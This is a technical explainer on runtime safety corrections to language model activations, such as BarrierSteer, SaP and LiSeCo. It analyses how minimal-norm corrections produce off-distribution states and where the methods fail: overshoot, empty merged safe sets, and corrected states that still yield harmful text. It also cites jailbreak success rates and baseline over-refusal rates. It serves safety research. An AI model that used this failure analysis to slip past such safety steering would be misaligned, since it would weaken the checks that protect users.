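# Minimal-norm safety corrections to language model activations: how they produce off-distribution states and what those states do to behaviour

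## What is being corrected, and what is a normal hidden state?

Minimal-norm safety corrections make a language model's output safer while the model runs, without retraining it. To choose each next word, a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A correction method checks one of these lists with a learned classifier. If the classifier labels it unsafe, the method replaces it with the closest list that satisfies a safety condition, and the model continues from there. In mathematics, "norm" means length, so a minimal-norm correction is the shortest change that satisfies the condition. Researchers call any deliberate change to hidden states during a run "steering".

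Even a small correction may produce a hidden state that the model would never have produced by itself. Training has fitted the rest of the model only to the states it does produce, so the effect on its behaviour may not be small.

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a program that breaks into a secure network, and wraps the request in a jailbreak, text designed to get past the model's refusal training. The model begins to comply, writing "Here is a simple program". In *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), software passes the hidden state at layer 20 to a small classifier for every token of the answer. The classifier returns a number, and if it is negative, the software alters the hidden state before the next layer receives it. The prompt and the model's weights don't change.

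### From tokens to hidden states and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for a given model (1,536 in the small model Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B). The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B), and each layer adds something to it. At any depth, the result is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state that a safety method edits is usually this sum for one token at one layer.

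A layer makes two additions. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update in a form that, for layer 20, comes to

h₂₀ = h₁₉ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

Attention moves information between tokens by adding to the current vector a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at the current and all earlier positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Most models normalise the vector before each part, rescaling it to a standard size. Doubling the length of a hidden state therefore has little effect on what the next part computes, but changing its direction can have a large effect.

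After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and starts again.

A correction at layer 20 stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, because later layers only add to the stream. Correcting one token's vector can also affect every token after it, because attention at later positions draws on earlier ones.

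### How a classifier becomes a safe set

To train the classifier, researchers start with prompts and responses that people or an automated judge have labelled safe or unsafe. They run the model over each pair and record the hidden states at the chosen layer. Each label applies to a whole response, but there is a hidden state for every token, so Tran and colleagues give every token its response's label. They argue that a hidden state carries information about the prompt and the answer so far, not just the current token. But this method also counts the full stops in a harmful answer as unsafe examples, along with the instructions. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses the hidden state at the final token as a summary of the whole text, then applies the resulting classifier at each step while the model is writing.

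By labelling every token, Tran and colleagues collected about 2.75 million hidden states per model from 320 harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Unsafe states made up 54% of the total for Ministral-8B but under 4% for Llama-2-7B, on which the attacks seldom worked.

The classifier is a function b(h) that maps a hidden state h to a number. In its simplest form, the training loss is max(0, −b(h)) for each safe state and max(0, b(h) + ε) for each unsafe one, where ε is a small margin. The loss is zero when b(h) ≥ 0 on every safe example and b(h) ≤ −ε on every unsafe one. The safe set is then every h with b(h) ≥ 0. Control theorists, who supplied the mathematics, call b a barrier function. BarrierSteer (Tran et al.) uses neural networks for b, so the boundary can curve. SaP (Chen et al.) uses many flat boundaries that together enclose a polytope, a many-sided region.

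The classifier b returns a number for every possible vector, including the vast majority that no text ever produces, but training constrains it only at the recorded examples. A vector therefore counts as "inside the safe set" whenever b's output is not negative, even if the model has never been in that state and nobody has seen what it writes from there.

A system that only detects unsafe states can tolerate this. It needs b to have the right sign only on states the model reaches, and it can stop the answer or hand it to a human when b becomes negative. Tran and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that hidden-state classifiers are already good enough to detect unsafe states in production systems, and say their own correction method is not yet ready for production. Correction is more demanding because the software has to construct a new vector, and the classifier has to be right about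 that vector too.

A method that detects unsafe hidden states well may still correct them poorly. In an experiment by Tran and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B, attacks on the undefended model succeeded 19.5% of the time. The researchers then used the learned barrier to trigger different corrections. Attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time when the correction added a fixed vector, and 12.5% when it removed a fixed direction from the hidden state. With BarrierSteer's own correction, which depends on the current state, no attacks succeeded. In Chen and colleagues' work on Llama-2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier sorted safe from unsafe text more accurately than their polytope (97.3% against 91.2%), yet they report that steering with the polytope gave the better defence.

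### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

Whether a corrected state is "normal" depends on what the word means, and researchers use at least three definitions.

The most direct definition of a normal hidden state is statistical. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, record the hidden states at one layer, and treat them as samples from a natural distribution. A state is off-distribution if it is very improbable under that distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution's density in 4,096 dimensions, so in practice researchers compare samples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three techniques that interpretability researchers use to edit hidden states. In each case, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

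They also give a simple example of how this happens, in which the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of one natural state, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, r), gives (r, r). This new state is about 1.41r from the origin, well outside the disc, even though each of its coordinates has a value found in a natural state.

This definition depends on what counts as ordinary text. Some jailbreaks are near-gibberish strings, and the hidden states they produce may already be improbable before any correction.

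On a geometric definition, natural hidden states occupy only a thin, curved region of the space, the activation manifold, and a state is more abnormal the further it lies from that region. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalises this with two explicit assumptions. The first is that, for inputs the model handles well, the hidden state lies within a distance ε of a low-dimensional set with probability at least 1 − δ. The second is that the rest of the model decodes a state less reliably the further it is from that set. The curves derived from these assumptions closely fit the measured loss of performance as steering gets stronger. But the fits relate performance to steering strength and can be computed without knowing where the manifold is, so the manifold remains a working hypothesis, though a natural one.

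Under the strictest definition, a hidden state is normal only if some input could produce it. Prompts are countable, so they can reach only countably many points in the continuous space of states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses this to prove that adding a steering vector produces, with probability one, a state that no prompt can reach. Roughly, the squared distance between a steered state and any given state that a prompt can reach is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, and the paper shows that this one is not zero everywhere. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, not the rounded arithmetic of a real computer. They cover fixed vectors added at every token, so they don't cover a minimal-norm correction, whose size and direction depend on the current state.

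Unreachability alone is weak evidence of harm. Changing the last decimal place of one coordinate would normally make a state unreachable, but no later layer would behave noticeably differently.

The definitions can also contradict one another. If natural states lay on the surface of a sphere, their average would sit at the centre, as far from the surface as any point inside can be. Yet the centre would be as typical as possible by covariance-weighted distance, which measures how far a state is from the mean relative to the natural spread in each direction. Real models show milder versions of this. Mishra and colleagues searched for the tokens whose natural states came closest to the steered ones. Even with strong steering, they mostly got the original prompt back, although no prompt they tried reproduced the steered states.

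In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the measures by planting extra pathways in language models. These pathways stay silent on all the test prompts and fire only when an edit pushes the later computation out of its usual range. Liu and Chen then checked whether distance at the edited layer could identify the edits that produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. They scored each measure from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. For one type of pathway in GPT-2, on a task about choosing "he" or "she", covariance-weighted distance scored 0.69, while distance from a local flat approximation to the manifold scored 0.38, below chance, on the same edits. In Qwen2.5-7B, both scored below chance, at 0.32 and 0.21. These were interpretability edits, not safety corrections, but the results are a good reason to ask which measure supports any claim that a corrected state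 is "close to normal".

### How researchers measure the effects

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response judged harmful, usually by another language model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the prompt against the model with the correction switched on, which is a much harder test than replaying old jailbreaks. If the judge checks only for harm, gibberish counts as harmless, so a correction that wrecks the model's ability to write would achieve a very low ASR.

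Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous on the surface, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The four models that Tran and colleagues studied already refused between 20% and 42% of these prompts before any correction.

Two benchmarks serve as proxies for general ability. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, and mainly tests knowledge. GSM8K has school mathematics word problems that require the model to write out several steps of reasoning. The relevant measure is the change from the same model's score without the correction. A steady score is ambiguous, because a method that intervenes only on states it labels unsafe may hardly ever intervene on a history question. In that case, the score is steady because almost no states were corrected, and it doesn't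 measure how well the model performs from a corrected state.

Perplexity measures fluency. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and for a text of T tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the log probabilities).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Researchers either compute the steered model's perplexity on a fixed text or have a separate model score what the steered model writes. Lower is usually better, although a text that keeps repeating one phrase can also score very low.

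### Two questions

A correction that produces an off-distribution state may or may not disrupt the model's normal processing. Grant and colleagues point out that some departures from the natural distribution lie in directions that later layers ignore, so they have no effect, while others trigger computations that never run on natural input.

Tran and colleagues state that meeting a constraint at one layer does not guarantee safe text, because later layers can still turn a hidden state that passes the classifier into unsafe text. A model may process a corrected state without trouble and still write a harmful program, or it may produce harmless nonsense.

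## How is the smallest correction computed?

The simplest safe set has one flat boundary, with safe states on one side and unsafe states on the other. Its classifier computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, b(h) = w·h + c. Because the boundary is flat, there is an exact formula for the nearest safe state.

Suppose b(h) is negative, and write d for the correction. The corrected state h + d is safe when w·d ≥ −b(h). The dot product w·d can't exceed ‖w‖‖d‖, the product of the two lengths, and it equals that product only when d points in the same direction as w. The shortest correction that works therefore points along w and has length −b(h)/‖w‖. A formula that also covers states that are already safe is

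h′ = h + max(0, −b(h)) w / ‖w‖².

For a two-dimensional example, take w = (3, 4), c = −10 and h = (1, 1). Then b(h) = −3 and ‖w‖² = 25, so the correction is (3/25) × (3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. The corrected state (1.36, 1.48) lies on the boundary, where b = 0.

Multiplying b by ten would not change the correction, because b(h) and w would each grow tenfold while ‖w‖² would grow a hundredfold. This is convenient because training makes b positive or negative in the right places but doesn't fix its overall scale.

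### One plane per layer

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) apply this formula at several layers. At each layer they train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum W·h of the hidden state's coordinates and converts it to a probability with a sigmoid function. For toxicity, they use 30,000 online comments scored by an existing toxicity classifier, and fit the probe to predict each score from the hidden state at the comment's last token.

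While the model writes, the software runs the probe on the current token's hidden state at each chosen layer. The user sets a limit p on the probability of toxicity. If the probe's estimate is above p, the software replaces the state with

h′ = h + (ln(p/(1−p)) − W·h) W / ‖W‖².

This is the half-space formula with b(h) = ln(p/(1−p)) − W·h. The logarithm converts the limit from a probability to the scale of the weighted sum. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about −2.2 for p = 0.1, so a stricter limit moves the boundary and lengthens the correction. The user can also set a minimum, which makes the allowed region a slab between two parallel planes. The software then moves the state back to whichever plane it has crossed. Because this can raise a score as well as lower it, Cheng and Amo Alonso use the method to change the sentiment of a text and to switch the model from English to Spanish.

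Cheng and Amo Alonso began with the problem of choosing the corrections at all layers together to minimise the sum of their squared lengths. A correction at layer 12 changes what arrives at layer 13, so solving this problem means working backwards through the network for every token. Even then, a solver might miss the best answer because the layers are so nonlinear. They therefore drop the link between layers and solve each layer separately. Each correction is the shortest for the state that arrives at that layer, but the set of corrections may not be the smallest overall. For example, a slightly longer correction at layer 12 might have made three later ones unnecessary. They accept this because they minimise length only to keep the model close to its normal behaviour, and the constraint still holds at every layer they correct.

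### Many planes and a different ruler

A single plane may describe safety poorly, since text can be harmful in many unrelated ways. SaP, by Chen and colleagues, first passes the hidden state through a "concept encoder", which multiplies the state by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. It then applies many linear constraints, called facets, to the resulting features, and counts a state as safe only if it satisfies all of them. Tran and colleagues reran SaP with its released settings, which gave 16,384 features and 30 facets.

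The training loss penalises every facet that a safe example violates. For each unsafe example, an assignment rule picks one facet, and the loss penalises that facet if the example satisfies it. Another penalty keeps most features at zero, which encourages different facets to respond to different kinds of harm.

The facets are flat in the space of features, but in the space of hidden states the boundary bends wherever a feature switches on or off, so the half-space formula no longer applies. Chen and colleagues instead search over hidden states for the h′ that minimises ‖h′ − h‖₁ while satisfying every facet's constraint. This is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates. LiSeCo uses the L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance.

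The smallest correction can differ greatly depending on how distance is measured. For a single plane, the smallest L1 correction puts the whole change into the coordinate with the largest weight. In the example above, it adds 0.75 to the second coordinate and leaves the first alone. This correction is shorter than the L2 correction in L1 length (0.75 against 0.84) but longer in straight-line (L2) length (0.75 against 0.6). In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an exact L1 correction to one plane could make a large change to a single coordinate, while the L2 correction would usually make small changes to nearly all of them.

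SaP approximates the smallest L1 correction. Chen and colleagues turn the constraints into penalties and take a few gradient steps, each of which moves the state slightly in the direction that most reduces the total of distance and penalties. The version that Tran and colleagues ran takes 100 steps of size 0.01 on an objective whose two main terms are the L1 distance divided by the number of coordinates and twice the total violation of the facets.

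The distance part has very little influence in that version. With 4,096 coordinates, it can move each coordinate by a total of at most 100 × 0.01 / 4,096, or about 0.00024, over all 100 steps. The final state therefore depends almost entirely on the steps that reduce violations. It may well be close to the original state, but the procedure does little to make it the closest safe one.

The search also takes time. Tran and colleagues found that Qwen2-1.5B took 35 seconds to answer one set of harmful requests without any correction, 102 seconds with SaP and 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, which replaces the search with a formula.

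### Barrier functions in robotics

BarrierSteer's formula comes from robotics. Imagine a robot driving towards a wall, and let b be its distance from the wall. A controller that checks only whether b ≥ 0 will act when the robot touches the wall, which is too late to brake. Control engineers therefore limit how fast b may fall:

rate of change of b ≥ −α b,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 4 metres from the wall may approach at up to 2 metres per second, a robot 1 metre away may approach at half a metre per second, and a robot at the wall may not approach at all. If b is already negative, the right-hand side is positive, so b has to rise. A function b for which some control action can always meet this condition is a control barrier function.

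By the chain rule, the rate of change of b is the dot product of its gradient ∇b (the direction in which b rises fastest, with a length equal to the slope) and the robot's velocity. At any given position, the condition is therefore linear in the velocity, however curved the boundary is. The controller finds the velocity that meets the condition and is closest to the one the robot would otherwise have had. This is a quadratic program (QP), because the squared distance between the two velocities is a quadratic objective and the constraint is linear.

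### BarrierSteer's velocity

Tran and colleagues apply this to language models by treating the hidden state at layer 20 as a position and the token count as time. The "velocity" at token t is v = h_t − h_(t−1), the difference between the states of two consecutive tokens.

The analogy with a robot is loose. A robot passes through every point between two positions, and if it is moving slowly, its next position is close to its last. A language model computes each token's state in a separate pass through its layers, with no intermediate states between one token's state and the next. Tran and colleagues don't model how a correction at one token changes the state at the next. They assume that the controller can set the velocity directly, and they acknowledge that this simplifies what a transformer does.

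Write g for the gradient of b at h_t. For a single barrier, BarrierSteer finds the velocity u that minimises ‖u − v‖² subject to

g·u + α b(h_t) ≥ 0,

and then sets the corrected state to h′_t = h_(t−1) + u.

The geometry is the same as for the half-space, but in the space of velocities. The closest acceptable velocity is u = v + m g, where

m = max(0, −α b(h_t) − g·v) / ‖g‖².

Substituting this into the update gives

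h′_t = h_(t−1) + (h_t − h_(t−1)) + m g = h_t + m g.

The previous state cancels everywhere except in m, so BarrierSteer pushes the current state along the barrier's gradient, as the half-space formula does. It differs only in how far it pushes, because it replaces the half-space formula's max(0, −b(h_t)) with max(0, −α b(h_t) − g·v).

With a flat boundary and a gradient of length 1, the effect is easy to calculate. In that case g·v is exactly b(h_t) − b(h_(t−1)), and the barrier value after the correction is

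b(h′_t) = b(h_(t−1)) + max(b(h_t) − b(h_(t−1)), −α b(h_t)).

Suppose the current state has b(h_t) = −2, so that the nearest safe state is 2 units away. The actual correction depends on the previous token and on α:

| Previous value of b | α | Value of b after correction | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | −1.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 3.02 |
| +1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
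| −5 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

When the previous value was also −2, the velocity along the gradient is zero, and α sets the fraction of the distance that the correction covers. At α = 1 the correction reaches the nearest safe state, and at α = 0.01 it covers 1% of the distance. The velocity is always zero at the first token of an answer, because the algorithm starts with the previous state equal to the current one.

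The correction is the smallest change that satisfies the velocity condition, so it may fall short of the nearest safe state or go well past it. When α = 1 and the previous value of b was +1, the correction moves the state 5 units, although 2 would have been enough. When the previous value was −5, the correction doesn't move the state, which stays unsafe, because b has already risen by 3 since the last token and the condition required a rise of only 2.

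A tiny α doesn't always produce a tiny correction, as the +1 row at α = 0.01 shows. When α is close to zero, the formula is roughly b(h′_t) = max(b(h_t), b(h_(t−1))), so if b has fallen, the software restores its value at the previous token. This is enough to make an answer safe again if it has just crossed from safe to unsafe.

The overshoot depends on where the barrier is evaluated, which changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from February 2026, Tran and colleagues evaluated the barrier and its gradient at the previous state h_(t−1), where the step begins. With a flat boundary, this gives b(h′_t) = max(b(h_t), (1 − α) b(h_(t−1))), so at α = 1 an unsafe state always ends exactly on the boundary. In the later version, they evaluate the barrier at h_t but still apply the step from h_(t−1). In the +1 example, the software calculates the required rise of 2 from the current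 state, where b = −2, but adds it to the previous state, where b was already +1, so b ends at 3.

The overshoot could also build up across tokens. The first version overwrites h_t with the corrected state, which becomes the "previous" state for the next token. If the software combines this overwriting with the later rule at α = 1, and each new token arrives with b = −2, the corrected values are 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the incoming states do not become less safe.

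### Curved barriers

Each of BarrierSteer's neural barriers passes the hidden state through four hidden layers, of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units, and outputs a single number. BarrierSteer uses four of these networks by default. For Qwen2-1.5B, they have 23.6 million parameters in total, about as many as SaP's safety module. The software computes the gradient by differentiating through only these small networks, not the language model, which is one reason the method is fast.

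A gradient describes a curved barrier accurately only near the point where it is computed. BarrierSteer takes a single step, as if b kept the same slope all the way to the boundary. The step falls short if the slope flattens along the way, and goes too far if the slope steepens, because the gentler initial slope makes the boundary seem farther away than it is. For example, the one-dimensional barrier b(x) = tanh(x) is nearly flat away from zero. At x = −3, the boundary is 3 units away, but b is −0.995 and its slope is only 0.0099, so a single step with α = 1 and no velocity moves the state about 101 units.

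Training does little to prevent this. The loss is zero for any unsafe example already past the margin, however steep or flat the barrier is there, so the slope deep inside the unsafe region is mostly a by-product of fitting the examples near the boundary. Tran and colleagues' theorem concerns the rate condition, and they state that a single update is not guaranteed to reach the safe set.

### Merging several barriers

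When there are several barriers, the corrected velocity must satisfy one linear condition for each. Tran and colleagues handle this by solving the full QP, keeping only the two most violated barriers, or merging all the barriers into one.

The smallest correction still has a closed form when there are two barriers. If the correction for one barrier also satisfies the other, the software uses that correction alone. Otherwise it pushes along both gradients, by amounts that satisfy both conditions exactly. The published formula uses a bracket that elsewhere in the paper means "the larger of zero and this number". If the bracket is implemented that way, the formula makes no correction when a single condition fails, and pushes towards the unsafe side when the condition already holds. Using the smaller of zero and the number instead gives the QP's answer.

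The full QP slows down as barriers are added. In the timing tests, it took 25 milliseconds per token with 4 barriers and 275 with 60, while the merged version took 1.3 and 8.8. Tran and colleagues recommend merging as the default.

A state is safe when its lowest barrier value is at least zero, so the natural merged barrier is the minimum of b₁, …, b_K. But the minimum has a kink wherever the lowest barrier changes from one to another, and it has no gradient at a kink. BarrierSteer uses a smooth substitute, called log-sum-exp:

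B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K)).

The constant κ controls how closely B follows the minimum. Call the lowest barrier value m. The largest term in the sum is e^(−κm), so the sum is at least e^(−κm) and at most K times that. Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ gives

m − ln(K)/κ ≤ B(h) ≤ m.

B is never higher than the smallest barrier value, so a state with B ≥ 0 satisfies every barrier. B can be lower than that value by up to ln(K)/κ, and it reaches this limit when all the barriers have the same value.

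On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, Tran and colleagues used 4 barriers and κ = 100, so the offset is at most 0.014. This is negligible unless the barrier values are tiny. On the WildGuardMix dataset, they trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and merged them with κ = 0.01, so the offset can reach ln(14)/0.01, or about 264.

Suppose thirteen of those barriers have the value +5 and one has the value −1. The state is only slightly unsafe, by one criterion out of fourteen, but B is about −259. With α = 1 and no velocity, the full QP would require the violated barrier to rise by 1, while the merged formula requires B to rise by 259. If every barrier has a gradient of length 1 and all the gradients point the same way, the state moves 259 units. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, they partly average out, so the slope of B is lower and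 the state moves about 970 units.

The direction of the correction changes too, because the gradient of B is a weighted average of the fourteen barrier gradients. At κ = 0.01 the weights are nearly equal. The violated barrier gets 7.6%, compared with an equal share of 7.1%, so most of the correction goes towards raising barriers that were already satisfied.

There may be no state that satisfies the merged condition. B is negative whenever all fourteen barrier values are below 264. The barrier networks normalise their internal vectors, which limits how large their outputs can be, and the training loss doesn't reward values far above zero on safe examples. If the limit is below 264, the merged safe set is empty and no correction can reach it.

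In this test, values of κ well below 1 led to less harmful text than values of 1 or more. Tran and colleagues attribute the improvement to weighing more categories at once, but a much longer push would also explain it. Adding ln(K)/κ back to B would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the offset without changing the gradient. But the corrected B could be positive while one barrier was still negative, so it would no longer be a cautious estimate.

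The offset matters even more because the paper gives two rules for when to correct a state. Algorithm 1 corrects a state if any single barrier is negative, but in a remark about merging, Tran and colleagues make the trigger depend on B. On HarmBench the two rules disagree only about states whose lowest barrier value is between 0 and 0.014. With fourteen barriers and κ = 0.01, a trigger based on B would fire on almost every token unless the barrier values reached the hundreds, even if all fourteen barriers classified the state as safe. Needless corrections would not have affected the score in that experiment, because all 1,120 test prompts came from categories of harm and the researchers measured only how often the answers were harmful. Only the code that ran the experiments can show which trigger they used.

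### Fixed vectors, removed directions and many small steps

Older steering methods don't solve for a correction at all. In activation addition, researchers average the hidden states from safe answers, subtract the average from unsafe answers, and add the resulting vector r to the state for every token:

h′ = h + α r.

Here α is just a multiplier. In directional ablation, they remove the part of the state that lies along r:

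h′ = h − (r·h) r / ‖r‖².

Directional ablation is also a minimal-norm correction, but for a different constraint. It moves states on either side of the plane r·h = 0, which passes through the origin, to the nearest point on that plane. LiSeCo with a limit of p = 0.5 makes the same move along its probe's direction, but only for states on the wrong side of the plane.

The example from the start of the section, with r = w = (3, 4) and h = (1, 1), shows how much the position of the plane matters. The half-space correction raised b from −3 to 0, while adding r once raises it to 22. Removing the direction r lowers b to −10, further into the unsafe region, because the boundary doesn't pass through the origin. The half-space correction doesn't change a safe state such as (2, 2), where b = 4, but adding r raises b to 29 and removing the direction r lowers it to −10.

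Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, also start from barrier functions but use them to set a direction of travel, without a constraint to satisfy. Their barrier is the logarithm of a density ratio, which measures how much more common a hidden state is among desirable examples than among undesirable ones:

b(h) = ln(p₊(h) / p₋(h)).

If both groups of states formed round clouds of the same size, the gradient of this function would be the difference between their averages at every point. Activation addition would then be one large step along the gradient. To allow more complicated shapes, Zhao and colleagues rescale each state to length 1, compute a random selection of polynomial features (products of its coordinates), and fit a logistic regression to them. The gradient of the resulting barrier varies from state to state.

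Their method, ODESteer, follows that gradient in many small steps and recomputes the direction after each one, so it can follow a curved barrier better than BarrierSteer's single step. ODE stands for "ordinary differential equation", the type of equation that describes such a path. Because the software rescales every gradient to length 1, the path has a fixed total length T, which they choose for each model. The path doesn't stop at b = 0, and the software applies it to every generated token, even if the starting state was already desirable. ODESteer therefore doesn't minimise the size of the correction.

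Taking small steps may also avoid lengthening the state. Because the states are rescaled, the barrier depends only on a state's direction, not its length. If the software differentiates through the rescaling, the gradient is always at right angles to the state, so a path of very small steps turns the state without making it longer, whereas a single large step always lengthens it.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the small steps contribute by comparing ODESteer with a version that uses the same curved barrier but takes only one step. They scored answers for being both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral-7B scored 39.3% without steering, 46.4% with a linear probe's fixed direction, 58.1% with one step along the curved barrier's gradient and 59.9% with the full path. Falcon-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, and the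 full path scored one to two percentage points higher than the single step. Most of the improvement over the fixed direction came from the curved barrier, which gives each state its own direction.

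## Why can the smallest correction leave the normal range of activations?

LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer all measure the size of a correction in the raw units of the hidden state's coordinates. A one-unit change counts the same in a direction where natural states differ by hundreds of units as in a direction where they barely differ. A correction that is small in raw units can therefore be very large compared with the normal variation in its direction.

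Take a model with only two coordinates. Its natural states average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates vary independently. The classifier labels a state safe when 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ ≥ 4, and the software has to correct the average state, (0, 0). The half-space formula gives (2.4, 3.2) as the shortest correction, with length 4. It moves the first coordinate by about a quarter of a standard deviation and the second by 3.2. The covariance-weighted distance combines the two:

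√((2.4/10)² + (3.2/1)²) ≈ 3.2.

The correction that minimises this distance points along Σw instead of w, where w = (0.6, 0.8) and Σ is the covariance matrix, which here just holds the two variances, 100 and 1:

d = 4 Σw / (w·Σw) = (4/36.64) × (60, 0.8) ≈ (6.55, 0.09).

This correction is longer, but it ends only 0.66 standard deviations from the mean. The smallest L1 correction ends the most standard deviations away because it changes only the narrow coordinate. The last column of the table assumes that natural states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

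| What the correction minimises | Corrected state | Straight-line length | Standard deviations from the mean | Natural states at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | (0, 5) | 5 | 5.0 | 1 in 270,000 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 | 3.2 | 1 in 170 |
| Covariance-weighted distance | (6.55, 0.09) | 6.55 | 0.66 | 4 in 5 |

About a quarter of natural states in this example already satisfy the safety constraint, mostly because their first coordinate is high. The shortest correction satisfies it mainly through the second coordinate, which few natural states do. All three corrected states score exactly 4, so the classifier's output can't be used to tell them apart.

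The size of the effect depends on how much the natural spread differs between directions. If the widest direction has s times the standard deviation of the narrowest, the shortest correction can be up to (s + 1/s)/2 times as large as the best one in covariance-weighted distance. That is about 5 for s = 10 and 50 for s = 100. The two corrections are the same when w lies along one of the two coordinates, because Σw then points the same way as w.

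The shortest correction can also move a state closer to the mean. If a jailbreak has produced the unusual state (0, −3), which is 3 standard deviations from the mean, the shortest correction takes it to (3.84, 2.12), which is 2.2 standard deviations away.

Tran and colleagues derive BarrierSteer's formula from a quadratic program whose objective contains a weighting matrix. They set this matrix to the identity, which weights every direction equally. Replacing the identity with the inverse covariance would give the covariance-weighted correction, and covariance-aware methods make similar changes.

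### Why classifiers use narrow directions

So far w has been an arbitrary direction. In practice it comes from a trained classifier, and there is reason to expect such classifiers to rely on directions in which natural states vary little.

Suppose the safe and unsafe states form two Gaussian clouds with different means but the same covariance Σ, and write δ for the safe mean minus the unsafe mean. The best classifier compares the probability densities of the two clouds at h. The logarithm of each density is quadratic in h, but the quadratic parts are identical and cancel, leaving

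ln(p_safe(h) / p_unsafe(h)) = (Σ⁻¹δ)·h + constant.

The best classifier is therefore linear, with w = Σ⁻¹δ. If the coordinates vary independently, each one's weight is its difference in means divided by its variance. This helps classification because a given difference in means is more informative when the variance is low. But a small movement in a low-variance direction also changes the score a lot, so the shortest correction makes much of its change in that direction.

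The covariance-weighted correction points along Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ, the difference in means. Activation addition uses the same direction but a fixed length instead of one calculated for each state.

The effect grows when a classifier combines weak evidence from many directions. In a hypothetical example with 100 independent directions, 99 have a standard deviation of 10 and one has a standard deviation of 1. The safe and unsafe means differ by only 0.27 standard deviations in each. No single direction separates the classes well, but the best combination is right 91% of the time, about as often as SaP's polytope on Llama-2-7B. Two different corrections can bring the average unsafe state just to the boundary. The covariance-weighted correction moves it 0.135 standard deviations in every direction, halfway to the safe mean. The shortest correction moves it 0.07 standard deviations in each wide direction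 and 6.8 in the narrow one. The safe mean is only 0.27 standard deviations away in the narrow direction, so the corrected state ends far beyond it, where neither safe nor unsafe states occur.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides some evidence of this tilt in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei recorded the model's hidden states just before it responded to factual questions, covering 147 cases where it refused and 402 where it gave a wrong answer. The difference between the two groups' means was 63° from the direction a linear probe used to tell them apart. The mean difference had 96% of its length in the plane of the two directions with the most natural variation, compared with 47% for the probe direction. Kazei describes the probe as an approximation to Σ⁻¹δ, which is the direction the Gaussian argument predicts.

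The model was refusing questions it couldn't answer, not harmful requests. The probe also used only 16 principal components (the directions of greatest variation, after rescaling every coordinate to the same spread), which limited its use of directions in which activations vary little. A classifier trained on all 2,048 coordinates could tilt further toward those directions.

Real safety classifiers depart from the Gaussian model in several ways, some of which reduce the problem. For example, many training procedures penalise large weights, which in the linear case roughly replaces Σ⁻¹δ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10 in the 100-direction example, every direction gets the same weight, and the shortest correction moves the narrow direction by 1.3 standard deviations instead of 6.8. Accuracy is still 91%, so two equally accurate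 classifiers can produce very different corrections. SaP's training loss penalises its facets' weights, while the loss that Tran and colleagues give for BarrierSteer has no weight penalty.

The two classes may also have different covariances, in which case the best boundary is curved and the direction of the correction depends on the starting state. In Kazei's data, the lengths of the refusal states varied by about 5% and those of the wrong-answer states by 11%. SaP and BarrierSteer also use hinge losses, which are zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Many different boundaries can therefore have zero loss, and the Gaussian formula doesn't determine which one training will find.

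The difference in means is not an ideal direction either. When Kazei checked which output tokens each direction favoured, the difference in means favoured both the usual opening word of a refusal and words such as "current" and "present", because the refused questions were about recent events. A correction along δ stays closer to natural variation partly because it also changes whatever else usually differs between the two groups.

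### Is the boundary in an empty gap?

The smallest correction can also leave the normal range because of where it stops. LiSeCo moves an unsafe state only as far as the boundary between safe and unsafe states. If those states form two separate clusters, the boundary runs through the gap between them, where the model produces few states or none.

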